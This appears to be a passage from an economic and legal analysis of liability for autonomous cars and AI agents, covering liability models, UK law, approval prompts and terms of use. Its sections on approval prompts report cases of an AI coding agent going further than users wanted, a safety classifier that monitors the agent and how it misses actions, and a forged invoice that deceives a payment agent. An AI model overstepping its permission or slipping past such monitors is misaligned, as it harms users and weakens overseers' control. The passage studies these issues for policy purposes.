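That result depends on users being inattentive without knowing it. If they were always fully attentive, interventions would do no harm and the liability rule wouldn't matter. In an extension of the model, every user knows her limits and can be more attentive with effort. The best rule is then to make users fully liable. This makes them more attentive, and because the price argument now holds, the manufacturer still has to take the harm into account.

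Holding users liable can make them more attentive only if they have some control over the device's risk. Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre (2024, *AI devices and liability*) tested this in a laboratory experiment in which participants played AI providers, producers and consumers. Liable consumers did more to control the risk of a semi-autonomous device. They had no control over a fully autonomous one, so liability only made them less willing to buy it.

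### When developers build too much

In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, harm can happen only when the human intervenes. The machine never makes a mistake, so we can't learn much from the model about machines that do. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, assume instead that both the AI and its user can cause failures that harm third parties. They also assume that the AI carries a risk of harm so extreme that making the company pay for all of it is impractical.

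A company that won't pay in full for its worst accidents has a reason to automate too much. Suppose that letting an agent handle one more kind of payment saves users $10 of effort per 1,000 tasks. Those tasks also bring $4 of ordinary harm and a one-in-a-million chance of a $12 million disaster, which is another $12 of expected harm. Automating therefore costs society $6 more than it saves. But if the company has only $3 million to lose, the disaster adds $3 to its expected bill. It weighs $7 of total cost against the $10 benefit and automates. If courts charged it more than $7 for the $4 of ordinary harm, it would not automate.

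Chen and Hua find that damages above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if they also discourage research. The extra charge on ordinary accidents makes up for the part of the extreme risk that the company doesn't pay for. This may also explain why the best level of liability differs between the AI and a human user who cause identical losses, as Hua told a seminar in Singapore (*Product Safety in the Age of AI*, 2024), since the extreme risk arises only when the task is automated.

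A well-designed liability rule can get both autonomy and research right if the research makes the AI safer generally, but not if the research specifically targets the extreme risk. In the version in *The Economic Journal* (2026), Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can work better than liability in the second case.

### A machine with two modes

Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, reach yet another result. They model a robot, such as a car or a surgical device, with an autonomous mode for conditions it can handle and a human-driven mode for the rest. The manufacturer is liable for accidents in autonomous mode, which it can reduce through maintenance such as software updates, while the user is liable for accidents in human-driven mode and can reduce them by taking care. The victims are bystanders who can't protect themselves. The manufacturer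 can spend more on research to widen the range of conditions in which the autonomous mode works.

As in the standard model of accidents, manufacturers and users take the right amount of care under either strict liability or negligence. But the rules can distort how many robots are sold and how autonomous they are. Suppose a trip in autonomous mode costs 2 in maintenance and 3 in expected harm, while the same trip in human-driven mode costs 4 in care and 6 in expected harm. The total cost to society is 5 in autonomous mode and 10 in human-driven mode, so autonomous mode is better. Now suppose the manufacturer is strictly liable and the user is liable only for negligence, which is how Langlais and Li describe present law. In autonomous mode, the manufacturer bears the full 5. In human-driven mode, a careful user bears only the 4 in care, and bystanders bear the 6 in harm. Switching to autonomous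 mode therefore saves society 5 but costs the manufacturer and user together 1 more. They may still want to switch for convenience, but their incentive is weaker than it should be.

In this model, moving the manufacturer from negligence to strict liability reduces both sales and autonomy, the reverse of what happened at a fixed low price in Obidzinski and Oytana's example. Stricter liability for users has mixed effects. It makes human-driven trips more expensive, which increases the value of autonomy, but it also deters some people from buying the robot. Autonomy falls in a small market, where the lost sales dominate, and rises in a large one. The published version, Langlais and Li (2025), concludes that the ranking of the rules depends on market size, but that strict liability for both sides is never the best rule. Their manufacturer is a monopolist, which already tends to sell too few robots,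 and strict liability can reduce sales further.

### Which assumptions matter

A simple comparison accounts for much of the disagreement. Take one kind of situation, such as merging onto a motorway in heavy rain. Let k be the effort the user saves if the machine handles it, A the expected harm if the machine acts, and U the expected harm if the user acts. Leaving development costs aside, society gains from automating it if

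k + U > A.

Suppose the developer pays a share a of the machine's harm and a share u of the user's, and that buyers pay for saved effort but overlook their own liability. The developer then automates the situation if

k + uU > aA.

Obidzinski and Oytana set A to zero, so the developer's liability can come only from handbacks, and raising u gives it a reason to hand back less. In Langlais and Li's model, the manufacturer never pays for human-driven accidents, so u is zero, and raising a gives it a reason to hand back more. (Their users anticipate liability, but a careful user faces none under negligence.) Chen and Hua include losses in A that no company could cover, which keeps a below 1 and makes automation look too cheap.

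The gap between a and u matters as well as their size. Suppose k is 1, A is 4 and U is 6. Automating would save society 3. But a developer that pays for all the harm the machine causes and none of the harm the user causes would lose 3 by automating, so it leaves the situation to the user, who causes more harm. The developer most wants to hand back situations where the machine still causes a fair amount of harm, and some of those are hard for people too.

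### Cars

Cars offer the longest record of developers making this choice. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no human backup within its limits, and a Level 5 car has no such limits. Cars at Levels 4 and 5 may have no steering wheel or pedals, and *Mind the Gaps* (2025) notes that liability at these levels falls mostly on manufacturers and programmers.

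Tesla has sold Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to private owners as driver assistance. After the first fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the company said that the system "still requires the driver to stay alert", which Obidzinski and Oytana quote as an example of the attention problem. Tesla made the same argument in a lawsuit that *Law Proofing the Future* describes, blaming misuse and inattention for the death of a driver whose car steered into a highway barrier. The plaintiffs blamed the design. The argument doesn't always succeed, and in 2025 a Florida jury put part of the blame for another death on Tesla. But a manufacturer whose car requires constant supervision can make it after almost any crash.

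Mercedes-Benz tried the other approach with Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States. WardsAuto describes Level 3 as the point where the vehicle takes on legal responsibility for driving under specific conditions. A car can't pay damages, so in practice that responsibility probably falls on the manufacturer. Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather. InsideEVs reports that it cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware.

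In 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and turned to MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it markets as "Level 2++". DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* reports that by November the new system could drive from door to door through city streets, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over throughout. A companion feature due in spring 2027 will allow hands-free driving on approved highways at up to 85 mph. BMW has made a similar move. S&P Global Mobility (2026) refers to BMW's "former" Level 3 system and says the supervised replacement, which allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h, costs a fraction as much.

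Both companies now sell cars that do more of the driving but leave the driver responsible for more of it. In Langlais and Li's model, liability follows the mode the machine is in, so the model doesn't cover this case. A Level 2 car can do nearly all the driving while the law treats the human as the driver throughout. This combination is close to the worst for attention, because the better the car drives, the less practice the driver gets and the more her mind wanders.

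Liability may not be the main reason for the switch. Mercedes cited American regulation and value to customers, and few people would pay $2,500 a year for a system that stops working above 40 mph. But these reasons are hard to separate from liability. WardsAuto notes that certifying a Level 3 system is complex and has to be repeated state by state, and a manufacturer avoids this by keeping the driver in charge.

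Liability can also deter a manufacturer from launching at all. *Smart products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2019) fits a model of a single innovator to data from the American car market. Making the innovator pay for more of the harm produced safer autonomous vehicles in the long run, but it delayed their launch and slowed sales. Lower sales gave the innovator less reason to invest in safety early on, so at any given date the cars were less safe than under a more lenient rule. Beyond a certain share of liability, the innovator dropped the project. Requiring a minimum level of safety before launch did better than strict liability in the model.

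High autonomy has survived where one company runs the cars. Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities, and its passengers have no duty to watch the road. When a car can't resolve a situation, it can request advice from remote staff working for Waymo, so the handback doesn't shift liability to a customer. Tesla also moved towards driving without a supervising owner through a taxi service that it runs itself, launched in Austin in 2025. The owner of a new Mercedes S-Class has to supervise it, but Soares reports in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that NVIDIA, which supplies its driving software, plans to offer autonomous rides in the car through Uber. Passengers would not have to supervise the car on driverless rides.

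This pattern fits the price argument. A taxi operator maintains the cars, sees how they perform and can spread the cost of crashes over every fare. A private buyer might undervalue a manufacturer's promise to accept liability for crashes, and then the manufacturer can't charge enough to cover the cost of keeping it.

### The UK's authorised functions

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 writes the change of responsibility into law. It lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to intervene immediately. The authorisation lists the vehicle's self-driving features and the places and circumstances in which each may operate. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must then ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The European think tank interface says the framework shifts liability from the occupant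 to manufacturers or software developers once vehicles reach a certain level of autonomy.

A driver's immunity depends on which feature is driving, a more precise test than the car's level of automation. Someone in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while an authorised feature of the right kind is driving, and during that time she commits no offence through the way the car drives, such as by speeding or running a red light. She must still be fit to drive, and she is responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car. If she uses an ordinary driver-assistance feature, she has no immunity, however well the car drives.

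The Act also governs how a car returns control to its user. The car must issue a "transition demand" that she can notice and that leaves her enough time to respond, and it must be able to deal safely with the situation if she doesn't. She keeps her immunity until that time runs out. A manufacturer therefore can't escape responsibility by returning control a second before a crash, when an inattentive driver would do worst.

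This immunity covers criminal offences. Compensation falls under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which generally makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to work out whether the software or the driver was at fault before getting paid. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

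A manufacturer can still choose Level 2 by not seeking authorisation and selling a very capable car as driver assistance, which leaves the driver liable. The Act partly addresses this by making it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. That removes some of the commercial benefit of hinting that a car is autonomous while denying it, but a manufacturer that describes its car honestly can still keep the driver liable. The government planned to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how many manufacturers will choose authorisation.

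### From cars to software agents

interface argues that responsibility for software agents should likewise move to developers and other upstream companies as the user's control shrinks. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends extending the authorised self-driving entity model to robots, arguing that many will have no human in the loop to hold liable.

A rough equivalent of the car levels already exists. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses four levels from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

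- Human support: a person acts, with the system as a tool.
- Human-in-the-loop: a person approves or carries out each of the system's decisions before it takes effect.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system acts with nobody reviewing the action or able to stop it.

A Level 2 car is roughly on-the-loop, as is a budgeting agent that pays bills while its user watches a list of transactions. The study never counts the person harmed as the human in the loop. Liability law has no rule excluding that person, and under comparative fault a victim's own approval can reduce the damages she recovers.

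English law seems to be moving towards holding companies liable for harm caused by AI agents acting on their own. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, said it was "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce expects liability to depend heavily on the level of autonomy and on the supervision that someone exercised "or should have exercised". The words "should have exercised" give developers a reason to use the Level 2 strategy. A developer that tells users to supervise its agent can argue that they should have done so, whether or not anyone could realistically keep up with it.

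Full autonomy leaves no human supervisor to blame, but it can also make the victim's case harder to prove. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that claims then move towards the provider or the user, and proof of causation has to concentrate on how the system itself behaved. A passenger who did nothing can explain their case simply, but it is harder for someone who has to show why a model took one action rather than another.

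The attention problem also arises when professionals use generative AI. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who relies on an AI system that sometimes produces plausible falsehoods. The expert can't see how much the developer spent on accuracy, so only liability gives the developer a reason to spend. Making the expert liable is worthwhile only if it gets her to check the output and the checking is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough, she can stop checking, and the developer should be liable. In between, improvements in accuracy may lead her to stop checking while it would still be worth the effort.

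Handing control back to a person can work much better with software agents than with cars, because the person usually has more time to respond. A driver at 70 mph has seconds to take over, whereas an agent handling a doubtful invoice can hold the payment for days. If the user doesn't respond, the safe course is often to do nothing. Handbacks work this well only if the agent picks out the few cases that need a person.

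The UK's list of authorised functions would be harder to copy for AI agents. A carmaker can specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a feature works, and those limits stay the same until someone changes the software. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) stresses that an agent's autonomy shifts as people use it, and that the legal problems vary with the degree of autonomy and the context. The same agent might draft an email for approval and then pay a bill unasked. Connecting it to another account can create risks that its developer never tested for. Agents also have no general equivalent of compulsory motor insurance, so a victim can't rely on an insurer to pay first and argue about fault later.

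A narrower version might work. A developer could accept responsibility for "paying bills under $200 to payees the user has paid before" and leave responsibility for everything else with the user. Users would know when they had to watch the agent, and the developer would have a reason to add tasks only as the agent became reliable. But unless buyers valued the promise or the law required it, the developer could instead let the agent do nearly everything and describe all of it as supervised, as Mercedes and BMW have done with their cars.

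## Approval prompts and human review

A developer can let an agent do nearly everything and still have it prompt the user for approval just before the risky steps. The user may then catch a mistake. If she misses it and approves the step, her approval becomes evidence that she made the decision.

### What current agents ask

OpenAI's ChatGPT can carry out tasks on websites through a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT should ask for confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment, such as making a payment. For the desktop app, OpenAI also lists sharing personal information among these actions. A separate setting controls which websites ChatGPT may open. The user can review each new site, let ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it looks unsafe, or allow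 every site, which OpenAI advises against. ChatGPT should still ask for confirmation before a payment on an allowed site.

In November 2026 OpenAI launched a payment tool for agents that requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user sees the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase, for example by scanning a fingerprint or their face. These approvals leave a record showing which purchases the user authorised, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or dates. Visa also expects people to approve most agent purchases through a notification at first, Fortune (2026) reports.

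Other records have been less detailed. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which covers a product the company has since withdrawn, business customers' compliance logs included conversations but not the agent's individual actions. Such a log could show that a user gave approval, but not what the agent did next.

Coding agents ask for approval far more often. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can reduce the interruptions by accepting all edits within a project folder, writing rules that approve certain commands in advance, or bypassing nearly all the prompts. They can also use "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode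 is now the usual starting mode for interactive use.

Users can also ask Claude Code for a plan before it edits anything. If they approve the plan and switch to auto mode, that one approval can replace dozens of later prompts. They can also approve the plan and review each edit, or tell Claude what to change.

### Catching errors and collecting evidence

A prompt designed to catch errors looks different from one designed to prove that a human decided.

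| Design choice | To catch errors | To produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Only before unusual or irreversible actions, so that the user still reads each prompt | Before every action that might lead to a claim |
| Wording | What is odd about this action and how to check it | A general statement that the user has reviewed and authorised it |
| Timing | Early enough for her to make enquiries | Immediately before the action, so that her decision is the last one |
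| Easiest answer | Wait | Approve |

For the woman whose agent paid an invoice forged in her plumber's name, a prompt designed to catch the error might have shown that the bank details differed from those on his last invoice, and included a suggestion to call him on the number she already had. A prompt designed to produce evidence of her approval might instead have displayed a statement such as "I have reviewed this payment of $2,000 and authorise it" before every payment. If she paid ten bills a month, she might well have stopped reading it by the time the forged one arrived.

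An approval prompt that shows the items and the total lets the user see when an agent is about to buy the wrong thing. It also creates a record of what the user approved, which protects the user if the agent then buys something else. The same prompt would do little against a forged invoice, because a competent forger chooses a plausible amount and a familiar name.

Approval prompts have two aims: to give the developer evidence that the user approved an action, and to get the user to review it. These aims conflict most over how often to prompt. An extra prompt is easy for the developer to add and provides more evidence, but it leaves the user with less attention for the other prompts.

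### How often people catch a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Measuring how carefully people read the prompts requires a test that includes commands they should reject.

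Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and was just as effective in long sessions.

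Human review would have added little to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the earlier $100 example, a prompt had to prevent more than 25% of the harm to be worth its cost. Those costs were invented, but the testers' 13.6% catch rate suggests that routine prompts may often not be worth their cost.

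The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk, so programmers protecting their own data may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers in auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Its evidence from real use is weaker because users choose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval because the work is risky. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

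The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, when a developer produces a log of approvals, a court has to decide whether approval of one action covers another.

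Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A developer could argue that these users accepted the risk of everything that followed, even though they reviewed none of it.

The switch to auto mode doesn't fit the theory of blame relocation neatly. Anthropic's software now makes decisions that users used to approve, and convenience and longer unattended work seem to have mattered more to the company than having evidence of that approval. The economic model also predicts less relocation of blame when customers are well informed, as many programmers are. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and manual mode remains the default for organisations using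 its settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, is not universal. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) cites research in which managers relied too heavily on AI advice, while radiologists made too little use of AI predictions. Social workers in child protection changed their decisions in response to an algorithm's risk scores but showed no significant bias in either direction. Requiring a human decision could therefore do harm in radiology if doctors overrule correct predictions.

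### Users who misjudge accuracy

Whether a user should be liable depends partly on whether she knows how accurate the system is. Obidzinski and Oytana model an AI that makes a prediction, such as whether a patient has cancer, and a user who judges something the AI can't, such as whether treatment would benefit this patient. When the prediction favours a risky decision, the user goes ahead unless her own judgment gives her a reason not to. If the prediction is wrong, her decision may harm someone else.

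Let q be the AI's true accuracy, q̃ the accuracy the user believes it has, and α her share of liability. G is the harm that one more unit of effort would prevent if the prediction were wrong. She keeps adding effort until

marginal cost of effort = α(1 − q̃)G.

For society, the right-hand side should be (1 − q)G. The user's right-hand side equals this if she bears all the liability and judges the accuracy correctly. She will then also pay what greater accuracy is worth, so the manufacturer will invest the right amount in it, and full user liability is the best rule.

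Suppose the AI is 90% accurate but she believes it is 95% accurate. She thinks errors are half as common as they are, so even with full liability she checks only as carefully as she would if she bore half of it. The same happens if the AI is 99% accurate and she believes it is 99.5% accurate. As systems improve, a smaller misjudgment is enough to reduce her effort by the same amount.

The manufacturer can profit from users' mistakes about accuracy because it charges for the accuracy they think they are getting. It invests too much in an improvement when users overestimate how much it helps, and too little when they underestimate it, because then it can't charge for the full value.

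Obidzinski and Oytana find that shifting part of the liability from the user to the manufacturer can help or hurt overall. Users who bear less of the liability have less reason to check for errors. The manufacturer gains a direct reason to avoid errors, but a more accurate product also makes users check less, and the manufacturer now pays for some of the errors they miss. Obidzinski and Oytana add that a monopolist has no reason to correct its users' overconfidence, although a competitor might want to correct what people believe about a rival's product.

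If users underestimate the AI's accuracy instead, full liability makes them check too much. Some may not use the AI at all, even when it would reduce harm.

In this model, courts can't observe how much effort the user puts into her judgment, so they can't hold her liable only when she was careless. An approval prompt doesn't solve that problem, because it records a tap that looks much the same whether she spent ten minutes on the invoice or never read it. Recording how long the screen was open would help a little.

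### When a better system stops people checking

In De Chiara and colleagues' model of AI hallucinations, holding the expert liable encourages her to check the AI's output, while holding the developer liable encourages it to invest in accuracy. They illustrate the trade-off with a numerical example that could describe a doctor deciding whether to give a risky treatment. The treatment is worth 4 to her, but for 30% of patients it is the wrong choice, which causes harm of 20 and a reputational loss of 4 for her. The AI recommends for or against treatment, and its advice is correct unless it hallucinates, in which case the advice is no better than a coin toss. Checking a favourable recommendation costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations.

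The table applies their formulas to these numbers. "Value" means the benefit of treatment minus harm, reputational loss, checking and the developer's investment.

| AI's reliability before the developer invests | Does a liable doctor check? | Value if the doctor is liable | Value if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 65% | Yes | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 80% | Yes | 2.04 | 2.19 |
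| 90% | No | 2.36 | 2.60 |

If the developer is liable, the doctor in this example never checks the AI's output. Her checking matters a great deal while the AI is unreliable, so it is better to hold her liable then. Above about 65% reliability, the developer's investment is worth more than her checking. Above about 89%, the doctor doesn't check even if she is liable, so holding her liable achieves nothing that holding the developer liable wouldn't achieve better.

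A more accurate AI can also leave patients worse off. Suppose the doctor's reputational loss is 20 instead of 4, which gives her a reason to check even if the developer pays for the harm. She then checks only if the AI is less than about 83% reliable, although checking is worthwhile up to about 96%. If the AI improves from 80% to 85%, she stops checking, and the share of cases that end in harm rises from 0.6% to about 2.3%. Value falls from 1.95 to 1.78, even before subtracting the cost of the improvement.

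Skilled reviewers can also weaken the developer's incentives. A liable developer that expects a doctor to catch 80% of hallucinations gains only a fifth as much from making the AI more reliable as it would without review. It may then invest too little in reliability, so better human review can lead to a less accurate product.

### If the developer pays only when the user checked

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer is liable if the expert checked the AI's output, and the expert is liable if she didn't. This gives her a strong reason to check and still gives the developer some reason to invest.

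Under this rule, a record that a human checked the output would remove the user's liability, whereas a recorded "yes" to an approval prompt today tends to increase her share of the blame. A developer that controlled the logs would have a reason to keep poor records of checking, so the user would need her own proof.

The rule leads to too much checking, some of it purely to shift liability. Consider a low-risk decision that the expert would make whatever her check revealed. She stays liable if the check exposes a hallucination and she goes ahead anyway, so checking protects her only when it misses the problem. She gains from it if

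probability of harm × chance that the check misses the error × damages > cost of checking.

Suppose 2% of cases result in $1,000 of harm and a check costs $5. A check that exposes 80% of errors would save her $4 in liability, so she skips it. A check that exposes only 20% would save her $16, so she does it. The rule can therefore reward checks that miss most errors.

The compromise also stops working once the AI is accurate enough that nobody bothers to check. The developer then escapes liability and has no reason to improve the product further, so De Chiara and colleagues prefer ordinary developer liability in that case. At intermediate levels of accuracy, when the compromise is available, making the expert fully liable is best only if checking is worthwhile, she cares little about her reputation, and she can't prove what the check found. Those conditions may not be rare, because courts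 often struggle to establish even that a check took place, let alone its result.

### When a prompt protects the user

An approval prompt offers real protection if the user has time to review it, information about the likely error, the skill to judge that error, and a workable alternative to approving.

The time a user has to review a request depends on what else the agent asks them to approve, as well as on how long it waits. Holding a payment until tomorrow does little good if the user already has 50 other requests to review.

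The information in an approval prompt has to come from a source other than the agent's own account of its actions. If the prompt reads "Pay the plumber $2,000 for the boiler repair", it repeats the story in the forged email that fooled the agent. Anthropic dealt with a related problem in designing its classifier by hiding Claude's own messages from it, so that Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic also hides the web pages and files that Claude reads. When it tried including both, the classifier did worse at catching cases where Claude had overstepped.

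OpenAI gives ChatGPT users some independent information at one risky step, signing in to a website. A second model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing before ChatGPT shows it to the user, who can also inspect the live page. However, Obidzinski and Oytana note that explaining an AI's predictions to users hasn't been very successful at reducing over-reliance.

Whether users can review an action competently depends partly on what the approval prompt asks them. A household user can't judge whether an email's technical headers look genuine, but she knows whether a plumber came to the house in June. Reviewers with the relevant skills may still not pay attention. Anthropic's testers were professionals, and most of them approved a clearly dangerous command.

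The options a prompt offers besides approval matter because refusing can cause problems for the user. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. A plan covers the whole job before the editing starts, and the user can ask for changes instead of stopping the work. Some of those rejections surely reflect preferences rather than errors, but they show that people don't approve everything by reflex. In a bill-paying app, cancelling the payment of a plumber's bill might mean a late fee, so a button that holds the payment while the user calls the plumber would make it easier to refuse.

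The woman's brother, who owns half the money, never sees the prompt. If the agent asked both account holders before making a large payment to a new payee, he would have a chance to stop it.

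## Warnings, disclaimers and terms of use

A warning at sign-up or a clause in the terms of use costs the developer almost nothing and doesn't slow the product down, whereas an approval prompt takes up the user's attention every time it appears. A warning or clause can make harm rarer if it tells users something they can act on. Otherwise, it may only reduce the developer's share of the damages.

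### What a warning does in law

The most obvious use of a warning is to answer a claim that the company gave none. A court will then ask whether the warning was clear enough to help. The developer of the bill-paying agent might tell users: "This agent can't reliably spot a forged invoice. If a bill has new bank details, phone the company before you pay." This identifies the danger and a way to avoid it, whereas "AI can make mistakes" provides neither and is something most people already know.

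A warning can lower the level of safety that users may reasonably expect. The EU's new product liability directive requires courts to consider a product's presentation, including its warnings. But under its recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is what the public at large may expect. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

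If a company told users not to do something, it can argue that anyone who did it misused the product. This defence is weak where the misuse was foreseeable, so banning a common use gives the company little protection. Some statutes give such bans more weight, as Colorado's exemption for chatbots does. OpenAI's consumer *Terms of Use* took effect in January 2026, months before Colorado's act passed, and barred people from using output about a person to make decisions about jobs, housing, credit and the like.

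Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, a company must design a risk out of its product if it reasonably can, and can't rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The Restatement's reasoning is that warnings may not reach users, who may also be inattentive or have little motivation to obey them. Courts often follow the Restatement but don't have to. The previous version, from 1965, let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning.

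Suppose the agent's developer could cheaply have delayed the first payment to any new payee by a day. Under the 1998 rule, a warning about forged invoices would not excuse leaving out the delay. The rule makes economic sense because a warning may prevent less harm than a safer design. In the earlier example, $30 of error checking prevented $40 of harm. A free warning that prevented $5 of harm would be worth adding, but using it instead of the checking would reduce the net benefit from $10 to $5.

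### Who the terms bind

Terms of use are a contract, so a clause capping the company's liability applies only to claims by people who accepted the terms. Under the Restatement, disclaimers and waivers also can't defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury, even if the injured person accepted them.

Terms of use have more effect on claims for purely financial losses. American courts will generally enforce a cap on liability for such losses unless the customer had no fair notice of it or it is grossly unfair. Product liability law also gives the least help with these losses, so a customer trying to recover $1,000 faces both obstacles.

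The EU directive bars such caps and exclusions, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses like the woman's. She might have more success under a 1993 directive on consumer contracts. Under that directive, a standard term doesn't bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their detriment. OpenAI has separate terms for residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

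A company can still use its contract with the user to pass on the cost of a third party's claim. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users to indemnify the company, meaning to cover its losses, for claims arising from their use of its services. Suppose the woman's agent came with such a clause, and her brother won $1,000 from the developer. Her brother would keep his damages, and the developer could recover the $1,000 from her if the clause was enforceable and she had the money. OpenAI's consumer terms require this kind of indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

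### What users of current agents agree to

The research project Loyal Agents reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four made users bear the risk of relying on the product, and none accepted a duty of loyalty in return. The terms were not materially different for paying subscribers.

OpenAI has since launched personal agents called Dots, which can send messages and buy things. The table compares the terms and guidance for three companies' agents.

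| | OpenAI's Dots | Google's Gemini agents | Anthropic's Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for what the agent does | The user, including for what it shares and buys | The user, according to Google's notice on Android screen automation | The user, for "all Actions" |
| What the user should check | Actions and communications, with oversight that suits the task | Confirmation requests, important tasks and anything where a mistake could be a problem | Every output or action, before relying on it |
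| The most the company will owe the user | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |

OpenAI's *Service terms*, as updated in November 2026, require users of Dots to give the agent clear instructions, set limits, review what it does and monitor their accounts. If a payment goes wrong, users must promptly raise the error with their bank or payment provider. Banks have been warning that customers must bear such losses themselves, so OpenAI and the bank might each refer a user to the other.

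Google's help page for its Gemini Spark agent, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, calls the user's active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk". The agent asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending messages and making purchases. But Spark can run up to 15 tasks at a time and work on a schedule, and Google warns that users who are offline may be unable to stop an unintended action. It advises them not to schedule sensitive tasks. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that Gemini can make purchases or share data "unexpectedly".

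These instructions resemble a carmaker's requirement that drivers watch the road while using Level 2 automation. People buy an agent so that they don't have to supervise the work, but the terms let the developer argue that they should have. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts casts doubt on how much such supervision achieves.

The caps also change which precautions are worthwhile for the developer. After a year, a user who pays $20 a month can recover at most $240 under OpenAI's and Google's terms and $120 under Anthropic's. Suppose the developer is liable for the woman's $1,000 loss, but a $240 cap applies. A spending limit that reduced her loss to $500 would save the developer nothing, because it would still owe $240. The developer still has some reason to prevent forged payments altogether, but no reason to reduce a large loss unless it can bring it below $240.

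Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that Muse will check with users before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and will show them a full record of what it has done. Purchases through Link, a payment service built by Stripe, come with free protection that covers lost or damaged items and includes a return guarantee on eligible purchases. The guarantee could help if Muse bought the wrong item, but not if it sent money to a fraudster or an email to the wrong person. Meta has been less generous with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. AiNews reports that the platform's terms gained new disclaimers and language on user responsibility days after Meta acquired it.

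Retailers have also started to write terms for shopping agents. According to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*, the American chain Target updated its conditions so that purchases by its planned Gemini-based assistant count as "transactions authorized by you". US payment rules cap a customer's losses only on unauthorised transfers. A retailer can't change those rules, but this wording lets it and the bank argue that the customer authorised whatever the assistant bought.

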